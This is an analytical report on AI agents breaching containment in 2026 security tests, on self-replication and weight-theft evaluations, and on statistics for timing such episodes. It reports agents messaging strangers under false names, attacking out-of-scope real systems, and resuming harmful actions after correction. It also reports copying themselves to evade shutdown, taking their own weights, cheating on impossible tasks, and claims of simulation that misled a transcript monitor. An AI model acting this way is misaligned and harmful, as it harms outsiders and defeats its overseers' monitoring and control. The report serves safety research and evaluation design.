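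AISI found out on 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged unusual traffic leaving a test machine. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. This was a quick recovery, and the agents apparently did nothing to prolong it. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and for up to three days before the alert nobody was watching the agents' behaviour as it happened.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and it worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left there. It can explain and apologise to the people affected, but it can't undo the deception or give them back their time. The maintainers had received messages from people who did not exist. Demir had given an accurate warning, which an apparently independent reviewer then contradicted. A member of the public, possibly Demir, opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and the agent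 briefly had access to that environment.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also mentions accounts and other material that the agents left behind after their runs, and AISI found that later agents discovered and reused some of it. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a GitHub login token that another developer's agent had left in public.

The agents' actions were containment breaches on the definition used here, which depends on the operator's limits and not on whether an agent leaves its sandbox. AISI stresses that no agent escaped its sandbox, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts the internet access that AISI gave deliberately with the accidental access in Anthropic's own tests. AISI's prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain what they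 could use the internet for. AISI concedes that this may have contributed to their behaviour. Still, permission to download tools can't reasonably cover writing to strangers under false names, and AISI treated those actions as unauthorised.

### How late the breaches came to light

The longest gap with exact dates is in a case where the dwell time is unknown. Bouke lists an incident in which an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal during a test on 18 June. OpenAI detected it 54 days later, on 11 August, and it was disclosed 44 days after that, on 24 September.

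The facts of this case are disputed. Bouke's source is a news report headlined "Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal". If the agent did only what an ordinary visitor could do, and its operator allowed that, there was no breach to time. If it did break in, detection took 54 days, however long the agent stayed.

The table gives both times, where known, for each case. Dwell times shown as ranges are estimates from the numbering of the agents' actions.

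| Episode | Dwell time | How it ended | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | not stated | tokens ran out | 6 to 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one of four runs | 45 minutes to 2.5 hours | target stopped responding | about 3 months |
| Claude Mythos 5, PyPI package | nearly all of a run of 10 to 34 hours | session timed out | not stated (found 24 July) |
| Anthropic's research model | 3.5 to 12 hours | agent stopped | not stated (found 24 July) |
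| Gemini, three websites | not stated | agent stopped | not stated |
| AISI's tests | 34.5 hours for the main sequence | staff ended the runs | up to 3 days |
| Australian portal (disputed) | not stated | not stated | 54 days |

AISI's tests are the only case in the table where people are known to have ended the episode. In most of the others, nobody tried to stop the agent, so there is no recovery time to report.

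Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives some reasons why the breaches in its tests were hard to spot. The breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary security monitors are also of limited use in a hacking test because they raise alarms about the hacking the agent is supposed to do, so the reviewer has to notice that one attack among many has the wrong target.

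The agent's own reasoning can make an intrusion harder to detect. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems, which uses another AI model to read transcripts, on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

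### Does it count if the agent thought it was a simulation?

The developers first attributed the incidents to badly set up tests. Anthropic wrote in July that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the agents had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. OpenAI gave a similar account of its own incident with Irregular, in which a model attacked a real website that shared a name with its fictional target. Irregular went further and argued that the main incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour.

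The explanation is partly right, because none of these intrusions would have happened if Irregular's tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But the open connection doesn't explain why one model carried on after recognising that its target was real while another stopped. The explanation also doesn't apply to AISI's tests, where the connection was deliberate and Mythos 5 again attacked outsiders.

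By September Anthropic had conceded that its July report relied too heavily on the model's own statements about its beliefs. When researchers showed Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run separately, it judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, it had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of its actions. In another experiment, they changed the evidence just before the model committed to its plan. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 11% of replays with the original evidence and 88% with stronger signs of a real network, but it went ahead about as often in both cases. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

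So the belief was at best convenient. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It also found possible signs of unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity, but treats that evidence as weak.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. When researchers added a notice to the website saying that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the site fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A direct note from the operator reduced the share to zero. The model would probably have accepted correction if someone had been there to give it.

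The best argument for excusing the agents is that nobody had forbidden them anything. This is a fair defence against a charge of disobedience, but it has much less force against the claim that a breach occurred. The line "You have no internet access" only describes the setup, and none of Anthropic's prompts said which systems were in scope. An agent that is ordered to attack and falsely assured that nothing around it is real has not obviously disobeyed. However, Anthropic had intended to keep the agents off the internet, and the companies they entered had not consented. OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in an incident database run by a group of mostly wealthy countries, classes the Irregular cases as an incident because the intrusions took place. The classification is AI-generated and isn't an official OECD view, but its reasoning is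 sound.

There is also a practical objection to excusing agents for what they believed. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. In every harmful run, the model had concluded that the situation was fake in some way. It was correct, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. But a rule that exempted agents who thought they were in a simulation would have exempted all of those runs, and whether an operator had anything to report would have depended on the agent's own reasoning.

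What the agent believed is still worth recording because it affects the remedy. Better isolation protects outsiders from an agent that was honestly misled, but an agent that explains away the evidence also needs different training, since it may do the same wherever its surroundings are ambiguous.

Another of Anthropic's experiments is more relevant to loss of control than what the agents believed. Researchers interrupted Mythos 5 shortly before it took harmful actions and reminded it that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. An operator who saw the agent obey such a correction might reasonably conclude that the episode was over, even though the agent could still take harmful actions a few minutes later.

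## Tests of self-copying and weight theft by models

If an AI agent copies itself to another computer, stopping the original no longer ends the episode. Since 2023, researchers have been testing whether models can do this. A complete copy needs the model's weights and the software that turns the model into an agent, both running on a machine with enough memory. Many tests cover only part of this, or all of it for a few minutes, so researchers can use "self-replication" to describe quite different results.

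### Four stages of copying

| Stage | What the tester checks | How long the copy must last |
|---|---|---|
| Copied file | the weights have arrived on another machine | no time at all |
| Running copy | the copy answers a message | long enough to load and reply |
| Independent copy | the copy still answers after the original is gone | past the deletion of the original |
| Self-sustaining copy | the copy pays for its computer and avoids shutdown | as long as the tester decides |

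A tester can confirm with one check that a file has arrived, and can confirm that a copy is running once it answers a greeting. To find out whether the copy is independent, the tester must delete the original and then check again. A test of whether a copy can sustain itself has no natural end point, because a copy that has run for 29 days may stop on the thirtieth when it cannot pay for its server. The tester therefore has to choose a period, as someone drafting a minimum-duration rule does.

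Later stages require the copy to do more, but they don't necessarily cause more lasting harm. A stolen file of weights reaches only the stage in the first row, yet whoever holds it can run the model for years, and the European Union's code of practice has a separate reporting duty for such thefts. An open-weight model's weights can't be stolen, because its developer has already published them. A running copy of such a model may do damage, but once that copy is deleted, no one has more access to the model than before.

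A model's score can change greatly depending on which stage of the task is scored. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and install a working copy of a model there, and recorded how far each run got.

| Model | Weights copied | Model started | Copy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
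| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 22% | 11% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 86% | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 97% | 94% | 81% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 56% | 33% | 33% |

Opus 4.5 would score almost as high as Opus 4.6 if the test only required copying the file, but much closer to Opus 4 if the copy also had to produce an answer.

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which makes a large difference for some models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs and produced a working copy in 12 of the other 36. Its success rate is 33% excluding refusals, which better measures its ability, and 15% across all runs, which better measures how often a request results in a working copy.

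The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models' weights sit on their developers' servers, out of the agent's reach, so Air and colleagues had those models install a Qwen model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 is therefore evidence that it can set up a model on a server it has broken into. Stealing its own weights from Anthropic would be a different and presumably much harder task.

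### The early tests

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (METR, 2023) describes an early set of tasks and uses "autonomous replication and adaptation" to mean acquiring resources, making copies and coping with unfamiliar problems. Four simple agents attempted 12 tasks and completed only the easiest. The copying involved GPT-J, an older open-weight model, rather than the agent's own weights, so there was no self-copy to time or delete. METR warned that these results gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

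A year later, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two systems, running on models from Meta and Alibaba, could copy themselves. The "red line" is a limit that many AI scientists and officials have said no system should cross. The Fudan group then extended the trials to 32 systems. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) reported that 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and that the best succeeded seven times.

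Under the researchers' definition, a copy must run, do everything the original does and not depend on the original to survive. The check at the end of each trial was easier to pass, requiring only that two programs were running on the target machine and that the copy answered a greeting. The researchers removed both the original and the copy before the next trial, so the copy never had to outlive the original. In the main trials, they had instructed the system to replicate itself.

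Pan and colleagues gave systems with larger models two hours and the others 40 minutes. They compared these limits to the time before a human supervisor notices an escape, but chose them mainly according to how long the files took to transfer. Two hours is a low estimate of how long a supervisor would take. AISI needed up to three days to notice its agents' activity in July 2026, and Anthropic found one of its incidents after more than six months. A system that ran out of time in the Fudan trials might have had enough time in a real company.

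### RepliBench and persistence

The best-known test from a government body is RepliBench, which the AI Security Institute published in 2025. It has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computing power, setting up a copy of the model there and keeping that copy running. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and renting machines from a cloud provider.

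RepliBench scores these skills separately and, as Air and colleagues point out, never tests them in a single run from start to finish, so it doesn't produce a complete copy that anyone could time or delete. They report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when one success in ten tries was enough for credit. This measure is generous because an agent that succeeds on only 7% of independent tries has a better than even chance of at least one success in ten.

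The institute has followed 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on average, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power. They were weakest at setting up a copy and keeping their access to the machine it ran on, the skills a copy needs in order to last.

To copy itself in practice, an agent would also have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance at each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. The institute considered success under real conditions unlikely when it published these figures in December 2025. The figures are now more than a year old, and the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 in the Palisade tests suggests that models may no longer be weak at setting up a copy.

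*SOCK* (2025) is a benchmark that combines results from five tasks into one score for overall self-replication ability. It also sorts models into a grid of levels. The grid is probably more useful than the score, because two models with the same score may fail at different stages.

### Longer runs in 2026

Air and colleagues tested whether a copy of a model could make further copies. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. The agent installed a copy of itself on a server in the United States, that copy installed another in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed one in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then ended the experiment while the last copy was still working, so nobody knows how long that copy would have lasted.

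If the model's 33% success rate held at every step, it would manage three copies in a row about once in 27 attempts. The chain is therefore better evidence that repeated copying is possible than that it is likely. The servers were also easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally have, and all had the expensive processors the model needs. Air and colleagues expect finding suitable machines to be the main obstacle on the open internet.

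In other trials, the researchers saved the state of a successfully copied machine and restarted it as the attacker for the next round. The original took no part, so this in effect tested whether the copy could act independently. A larger Qwen model produced a working second copy in 9% of these attempts and a third copy in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of these tests. A worm is software that spreads by copying itself from one machine to the next. The researchers built one around an open-weight model and ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. It installed itself on an average of 20.4 machines per run and produced up to seven generations of copies.

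Seven days is far longer than the Fudan limit of two hours, but the average of 20.4 measures how many machines the worm reached, not how long each copy would survive a clean-up. Some copies also depended on other machines. Small devices can't run a large model, so copies on those devices sent their questions to a model on a bigger machine. Without that machine, a copy couldn't have planned anything unless it could reach another machine running a model. The researchers had designed the worm to spread, and they kept it inside a contained network throughout.

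Anthropic has studied how models might spread more slowly on cheaper hardware. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole self-replication process in simplified tests. The simplifications included removing some security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Models small enough for household devices could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. In October, Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

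They estimate that the number of copies on such devices would double over a period of days. If it doubled every two days, one copy would become 128 in 14 days, the median time that intruders went unnoticed in Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Someone who found the copy in its first hour would have only one to remove. A rule that ignored the first hour or the first day would therefore ignore the period when the spread is easiest to stop. The group of copies can also outlast any single copy, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

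Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. They rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade, because the two studies they assessed on it had conflicting results. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so the rating is of little use for judging the models tested in 2026. They also found that none of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same result outside the laboratory. This limitation still applies to the 2026 tests, which rely on simplified targets or closed networks.

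### Copies that nobody asked for

In most of these tests, the researchers told the model to copy itself or built the system to do so. In a few, they left the decision to the model. In one Fudan scenario, the system was instructed to keep running and preserve ongoing processes. It then read a notice that its old version would shut down permanently during an upgrade, and it copied itself to another machine. Pan and colleagues accurately describe this as copying without explicit instructions, but the planned shutdown left the system few other ways to carry out its task.

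*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses a similar approach. It gives agents the task of keeping a service available as demand changes, and tests whether they replicate themselves. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than half of the models tried to do so. The 2026 version adds an automated process that regularly shrinks the agents' services to reclaim computing power. This comes closer than most tests to measuring whether a copy can survive removal. Still, a copy could survive a scheduled process that frees up resources much more easily than an engineer trying to find and delete it.

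The Fudan group also told one system to prevent its program from being killed. When they killed the program by hand, a new instance started immediately. This was a single run, and the system was following instructions. The result shows that one stop command can fail, but the researchers could presumably still have deleted the whole container, as they did after their other trials.

Most evidence on weight theft concerns what a model chooses when it has the opportunity. In a 2024 experiment, Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. According to Air and colleagues, the model then took its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. This tendency is worrying, although the researchers had designed the situation to bring it out. The experiment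 does not show that the model could have kept a stolen copy running anywhere.

The AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to December 2025, even as the measured skills improved. It also warns in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that a model with a perfect RepliBench score might still be unable to replicate and might never try. Such a score estimates only ability, so estimating how often a model would use that ability requires a test in which nobody tells it to.

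### When a copy is evidence and when it is an incident

If a copy answers one greeting before a researcher deletes it, that is good evidence that the agent can make a running copy. Repeating the trial shows how often the agent succeeds. Leaving the copy on for another week would add nothing to that finding, but it would be essential for claiming that the copy could sustain itself.

The copy was not a containment breach, because everything happened within limits the researchers had set. They supplied the target machine, asked for the copy and removed it when they had finished. If the agent had put the copy on a server that its operator had ruled out, it would have committed a breach in the same few seconds.

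Pan and colleagues saw agents end other programs that were in their way and delete files on the target machine to make room for the copy. The researchers found this concerning, but they had not forbidden it, and they owned the files. An agent that did the same on a customer's server would cause lasting damage even if its copy never started.

In a passage that Pan and colleagues quote, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for forbidding attempts at self-replication, "successful or otherwise", because an attempt reveals unacceptable intent. On his view, there is no need to measure how long a copy runs. The argument works well for a model that tries to copy itself unprompted, but badly for most of the tests above, in which an attempt shows only that the model followed instructions.

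### What the developers' thresholds require

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe which model abilities would oblige them to add protections or hold back a release. Pan and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all placed self-replication at the highest level of risk in their accounts of how advanced AI could cause harm. Two of the three companies have since moved it from that level.

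Anthropic's policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason to apply ASL-3, a stricter tier of safeguards. It defined early signs of the ability as a 50% success rate over a list of tasks, with no mention of how long a copy had to last. A weakness of defining an ability by a test score is that a model that fails because the testers set up the tasks badly would officially lack the ability. Air and colleagues report that the second version of the policy, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require ASL-3, and that the third version, in 2026, removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds.

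OpenAI's original framework listed self-replication among its critical risks. According to Air and colleagues, the second version moved it from the categories OpenAI tracks to those it only researches, so the ability no longer delays a release. Neither company has such a threshold in force, so neither has to decide how many hours a copy must run or whether it must survive an attempt to delete it.

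Google DeepMind has tested models for "self-proliferation". Pan and colleagues associate this idea and Anthropic's early work with phrases such as "surviving autonomously" and "maintaining a network of AI agents". Both phrases imply that copies must last, but neither specifies how long or what the copies must survive.

There is a reasonable case for a threshold that requires a copy to survive attempts to remove it. METR's argument for worrying about replication, which Pan and colleagues also quote, is that misaligned agents pose a limited risk while people can easily catch them and shut them down. A copy that any administrator can delete in a minute barely increases that risk. A developer could require a test in which a copy has to stay running for, say, 14 days while a team of engineers tries to remove it.

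A realistic version of this test would be dangerous to run. Uuk and colleagues suggest that for the most dangerous abilities, responsible researchers may never be able to reproduce real conditions closely enough to settle the question. A developer that waited for proof of long survival might first get it from an actual escape. It would be safer to set the threshold at an independent running copy, which researchers can test for in an afternoon on machines they own, and to treat long survival as a reason for even stronger measures.

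## An audit of 22 incidents and 102 evaluations

Incident reports are hard to compare with test results, which are rates over many runs. Bouke tried to express both in the same terms. He built a statistical model of a run, then checked 22 incident reports and 102 evaluations for the information the model needs. He found no evaluation for which all of it had been published.

### How the risk builds up over a run

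In the model, each attempt either ends the run or lets it continue until the agent has used up its allowed attempts. A run can end early in approved completion, safe stopping or escape. The statistical term "hazard" refers to the chance that a run still in progress ends in a particular way at the next attempt.

The hazard of escape, *e*, is again *a* × *b*, where *a* is the chance that the agent attempts something out of bounds and *b* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Two experiments that Bouke cites show why it helps to record *a* and *b* separately. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%, so the boundary failed in half of the runs that tested it. In the other, the agent made a prohibited attempt in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. The second agent made attempts in a slightly larger share of runs but succeeded far less often because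 its boundary was better.

Even a small hazard adds up over many attempts. If the hazards stay constant and *h* is their sum, the chance of an escape within *K* attempts is:

*F* = (*e* ÷ *h*) × (1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ)

The second factor is the chance that the run has ended in any way by attempt *K*, and *e* ÷ *h* is the share of endings that are escapes. In Bouke's example, the agent has ten attempts, never stops safely, and is as likely to escape as to complete the task. If each hazard is 0.01, the run has an 18.3% chance of ending. Half of those endings are escapes, so the chance of escape is 9.1% (Bouke's paper gives 9.2%). If each hazard is 0.10, the run has an 89.3% chance of ending, and the chance of escape is 44.6%.

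With unlimited attempts, each agent would escape half the time. A test that allowed ten attempts would make the second agent look five times as dangerous as the first, but a test that allowed a thousand would show no difference. An operator willing to accept a 5% chance of escape could allow the first agent five attempts and the second none.

If the task is impossible, the hazard of completion is zero, so an agent with unlimited attempts is certain to escape eventually unless it can stop safely or a monitor can end the run. With an escape hazard of 0.01 and a safe-stop hazard of 0.03, it would escape a quarter of the time. A way to give up may therefore matter as much as a stronger sandbox. In ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one group of tasks, but 9% of the time when it could flag a task for a human.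 Bouke points out that these figures don't show whether the model stopped instead of cheating or whether the new option changed what it tried from the start.

The assumption of constant hazards is doubtful. OpenAI found that its agents often turned to more out-of-bounds methods the longer they worked on a hacking task. Bouke estimates from one of the company's graphs that participation in the message board was about zero at the three lowest settings of reasoning effort and about 7% at the highest. Agents that share what they find are also not independent, so the chance of at least one escape among ten agents, each with a 9.1% chance, may differ from the 62% calculated by assuming independence.

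### What the audit found

Bouke searched for material dated between 1 January 2025 and 26 September 2026, and stopped when two consecutive rounds turned up nothing new. He included an incident only if it had a primary source, such as the developer's own report, and an evaluation only if the agent could take more than one step. Twelve of the 22 incidents happened in evaluations and only one in ordinary use.

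Twenty of the 22 incidents had an effect outside the operator's limits. The other two were designed experiments whose effects stayed in the sandbox. Developers write incident reports when something has got out, and rarely when a boundary has held, so these figures do not mean that boundaries fail 91% of the time. Other collections have similar gaps. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from the organisation's own tests that staff picked as the most interesting after a quick review. Staff had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating, and thought there were probably also failed attempts to cheat.

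The reports are more useful on what agents did at the boundary. In 13 incidents the agent carried on, and five reports don't mention stopping. An open internet connection contributed to 19 incidents. Six incidents involved a task that the agent could not complete within its limits, and in nine more the report is unclear on this.

The evaluations recorded much less about stopping than about misbehaviour:

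| What the evaluation recorded | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An outside effect or a rule violation | 87 |
| Safe stopping as a full outcome | 26 |
| Both of these as full outcomes | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, scored separately from successful ones | 11 |
| Exhausted budgets, fully separated from failures | 10 |

The figure of 87 includes both evaluations that looked for effects outside the agent's limits and evaluations that looked for rule-breaking, such as using a forbidden shortcut to pass a programming test. An agent can take such a shortcut without affecting anything outside its sandbox, so the number of evaluations that tested containment may be much lower than 87.

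Seventy-nine of the 102 evaluations grouped runs that exhausted their budget with runs that failed, or did not mention a difference. A run that reaches its limit after 50 attempts has not necessarily ended well or badly, because the tester stopped watching at that point. The hazard at attempt 40 is the number of escapes at that attempt divided by the number of runs still going, and merged results hide the second number.

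The word "attempt" had 17 meanings, from a single use of a tool to a minute of clock time, so two evaluations could have the same escape rate per attempt for very different agents. Bouke found at least some published step-by-step records for 26 evaluations. The evaluation closest to meeting his conditions has 840 published runs, which record blocked and successful attempts separately but not whether the agent stopped safely.

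### Impossible tasks and the message board

The audit includes figures on the agents that broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI reported that the hacking test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198.

If the agents discussed 100 tasks, they discussed 93 of the 198 never-solved tasks, or 47%, and seven of the other 700, or 1%. A never-solved task was 47 times as likely to be discussed. This ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks the agents discussed, so Bouke could calculate it without knowing that number. He had to assume that both of OpenAI's percentages refer to the same 898 tasks.

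The ratio supports the idea that impossible tasks push agents towards out-of-bounds behaviour, but it doesn't show that an agent was 47 times as likely to go out of bounds on any given attempt. Agents probably made many more attempts at tasks they couldn't solve, which gave them more time to find the board. Some of the 198 tasks may also have been very hard rather than impossible. The ratio is also based on discussion on the board, which hundreds of agents used without joining the attack.

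### How far to trust the counts

Bouke did the main extraction alone, using questions he had derived from his own model. A second extractor then answered some of the same questions without seeing his answers. For the 22 incidents, the two agreed 86% of the time on whether agents had coordinated, 77% on safe stopping and 55% on whether the task was possible. On the last question, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.33. Most of those disagreements were about whether to infer an answer that the report had not stated, so they were partly due to gaps in the reports.

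Agreement on a sample of 30 evaluations was also mixed, and fell to 50% on what counted as an attempt. In response, Bouke tightened the definitions, and a third pass re-coded 50 evaluations from the original papers. The codes for the other 52 still come from a single reading. Depending on how the doubtful answers are settled, between 19 and 27 evaluations fully recorded both outcomes, and as many as 90 merged exhausted budgets with failure. Whichever counts are right, most evaluations could not show how often an agent stops safely when it might have escaped.

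### When escape is the end of the record

Bouke's model treats escape as final. Suppose two agents each have their first outside effect at attempt 30. One returns within its limits at attempt 31 and alerts its operator, while the other spends the next thousand attempts copying customer records. Both runs are recorded as an escape at attempt 30, and none of the model's estimates would distinguish them.

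This is reasonable for a tester who wants to know how often a boundary fails, but it doesn't help decide whether a brief episode is a loss of control. Bouke recognises this problem when discussing Anthropic's research model, which stopped after it had entered a real company's systems. He notes that a "multi-state extension" could record the stop as a move out of the escape state, but he doesn't build one.

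Medical statisticians already use such multi-state models. In *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events*, Schmeller, Erdmann and colleagues (2026) analyse a trial in which 1,022 heart-failure patients had 3,016 further hospital admissions and 663 died. An analysis of first events would ignore every admission after a patient's first, and any death that followed an admission. In the multi-state model, patients can move between home and hospital any number of times, and can die in either place.

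For an agent, "home" would be inside its limits, "hospital" would be outside them, and "death" would be the end of the run. The model would need separate hazards for leaving the limits, returning, the run ending while the agent is inside, and the run ending while it is outside. From these a tester could estimate how many times an agent leaves its limits in a run and how long it stays outside, which would distinguish the two agents in the example. If an agent outside its limits had a 5% chance of returning at each attempt, and the run did not end first, it would stay outside for 20 attempts on average.

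The simplest multi-state model assumes that history doesn't matter, so an agent back within its limits is no more likely to leave than one that has never left. This is implausible for an agent that has kept a stolen password. Schmeller and colleagues describe a larger model with separate states for the first stay, the second and so on, but it needs more data. Their most easily interpreted measures, such as average length of stay, require that observation stops for reasons unrelated to how the run is going. A monitor that shuts down the worst runs would violate this condition.

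A tester also has to decide what counts as a return. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a study of how adversaries capture groups of agents, counted a group as recovered only after its score stayed below a threshold for three rounds in a row. Under one remedy, all four groups recovered by round 9 but relapsed between rounds 48 and 56. If the researchers had stopped watching at round 40, they would have recorded all four recoveries as lasting.

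### What a one-hour minimum would leave out

How many episodes a minimum-duration rule excludes depends on how long they usually last, which nobody has measured well. The figures below are illustrative, not estimates of real behaviour.

Suppose that episodes last 20 minutes on average and end at a constant rate, so that an episode already an hour old is as likely to end in the next minute as one that has just begun. The share of episodes that last longer than *m* minutes is then exp(−*m*/20). A ten-minute minimum would count about 61% of episodes, a one-hour minimum about 5%, and a two-hour minimum about 0.25%.

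The remaining 50 episodes would account for about 20% of the time agents spent out of bounds. They would not necessarily include the worst ones, since an agent can copy a password in seconds.

The share of episodes that a one-hour minimum would keep depends on how their lengths are distributed, even if the average stays at 20 minutes. If every episode lasted 20 minutes, the minimum would keep none of them. If just under a third lasted slightly more than an hour and the rest ended almost at once, it would keep just under a third. A mixture is more plausible, with nine episodes in ten averaging 5 minutes and the tenth averaging 155. The minimum would then keep about 7% of episodes, but these would contain nearly three-quarters of the time spent out of bounds. That makes a minimum easier to defend, at least for someone who cares mainly about total time.

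Intrusions by human attackers seem to be mixed in this way. If defenders discovered intruders at a constant rate, Mandiant's overall median of 14 days would mean that only about one intrusion in 400 lasted longer than 122 days, yet half of the espionage cases did. Agents may differ from human intruders, but anyone who assumes a constant discovery rate for agents should check that assumption against the longest cases.

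Short episodes are also more likely to go undetected. If an operator checks at random moments whether any agent is out of bounds, an hour-long episode is three times as likely to be in progress as a 20-minute one. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* (Akbari, Nakhaei Rad and Chen, 2025) describes the same bias in medical studies, which tend to include people with longer illnesses, so standard methods overestimate how long patients survive.

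As *Estimating duration in sex work from cross-sectional studies* explains, if the chance of discovery is proportional to length, the share of each length among discovered episodes is its true share multiplied by that length and divided by the average length. In the constant-rate illustration, discovered episodes would average 40 minutes instead of 20, and about 20% of them would last over an hour. The operator would think that the rule excluded about 80% of episodes, when it actually excluded about 95%.

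Other detection methods have different biases. A search through complete transcripts, like Anthropic's in July, need not favour long episodes. An alarm triggered by sudden bursts of activity may catch short, noisy episodes and miss long, quiet ones.

Time limits on runs can also make agents look quicker to return than they are. If ten episodes total 200 minutes, and four end when the agent returns and six when the run times out, the average episode lasts 20 minutes, but agents return only once per 50 minutes spent outside. If that return rate were constant and the runs had no time limit, about 30% of episodes would last more than an hour.

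### What logs must record

Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row per attempt, which includes whether the agent tried to stop and whether the test software obeyed. It has no clock times. Without them, a run of 2,000 actions can be converted into hours only by guessing how evenly the actions were spaced. An older format for describing cyber incidents, from the STIX Project, does have clock times, but for the familiar case of a human intruder. Neither format covers everything needed to measure an episode:

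| Time needed | Record per attempt | Cyber-incident format |
|---|---|---|
| First out-of-bounds effect | attempt number | yes |
| Return within limits | undated note, once per run | no |
| Any later exit | no | no |
| Someone notices | undated note, once per run | yes |
| First attempt to stop the system | no | no |
| System stops | attempt number, if a monitor stopped it | yes, as containment |
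| Lasting effect ends | no | partly, as restoration of service |

For incident reports, Bouke asks for separate dates for the event, its detection and its disclosure. Dates are precise enough to measure a detection time of 54 days, but not an episode of 40 minutes. The biggest gap is that neither format records the first attempt to stop the system, which is needed to calculate recovery time, the measure most closely tied to loss of control. The cyber format also allows only one entry per field, so if an agent leaves its limits twice, the second exit can't be recorded.

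A log should also show whether each record ends because the agent returned, a person stopped it or the run timed out. The software that runs agents can collect much of this automatically. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that times incident recognition separately from containment and recovery. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, likewise analyse detection delay and containment separately.

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that a timestamp is insufficient without the operation's input and result. A log might show that an agent opened a connection at 12:00 and closed it at 12:04, but someone still has to establish whether the connection was permitted and what passed through it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping all of an agent's inputs and outputs, with timestamps and identifiers for the session and the model.

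*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on a compromised agent should contain. The list covers messages, reasoning, tools and permissions but has no separate entry for times. The paper mentions that the machines may have inconsistent clocks, a problem that matters most for short episodes. If the clocks on the agent's and the victim's computers differ by five minutes, a four-minute intrusion may appear to end before it began, but the same error makes little difference to a 14-day intrusion.

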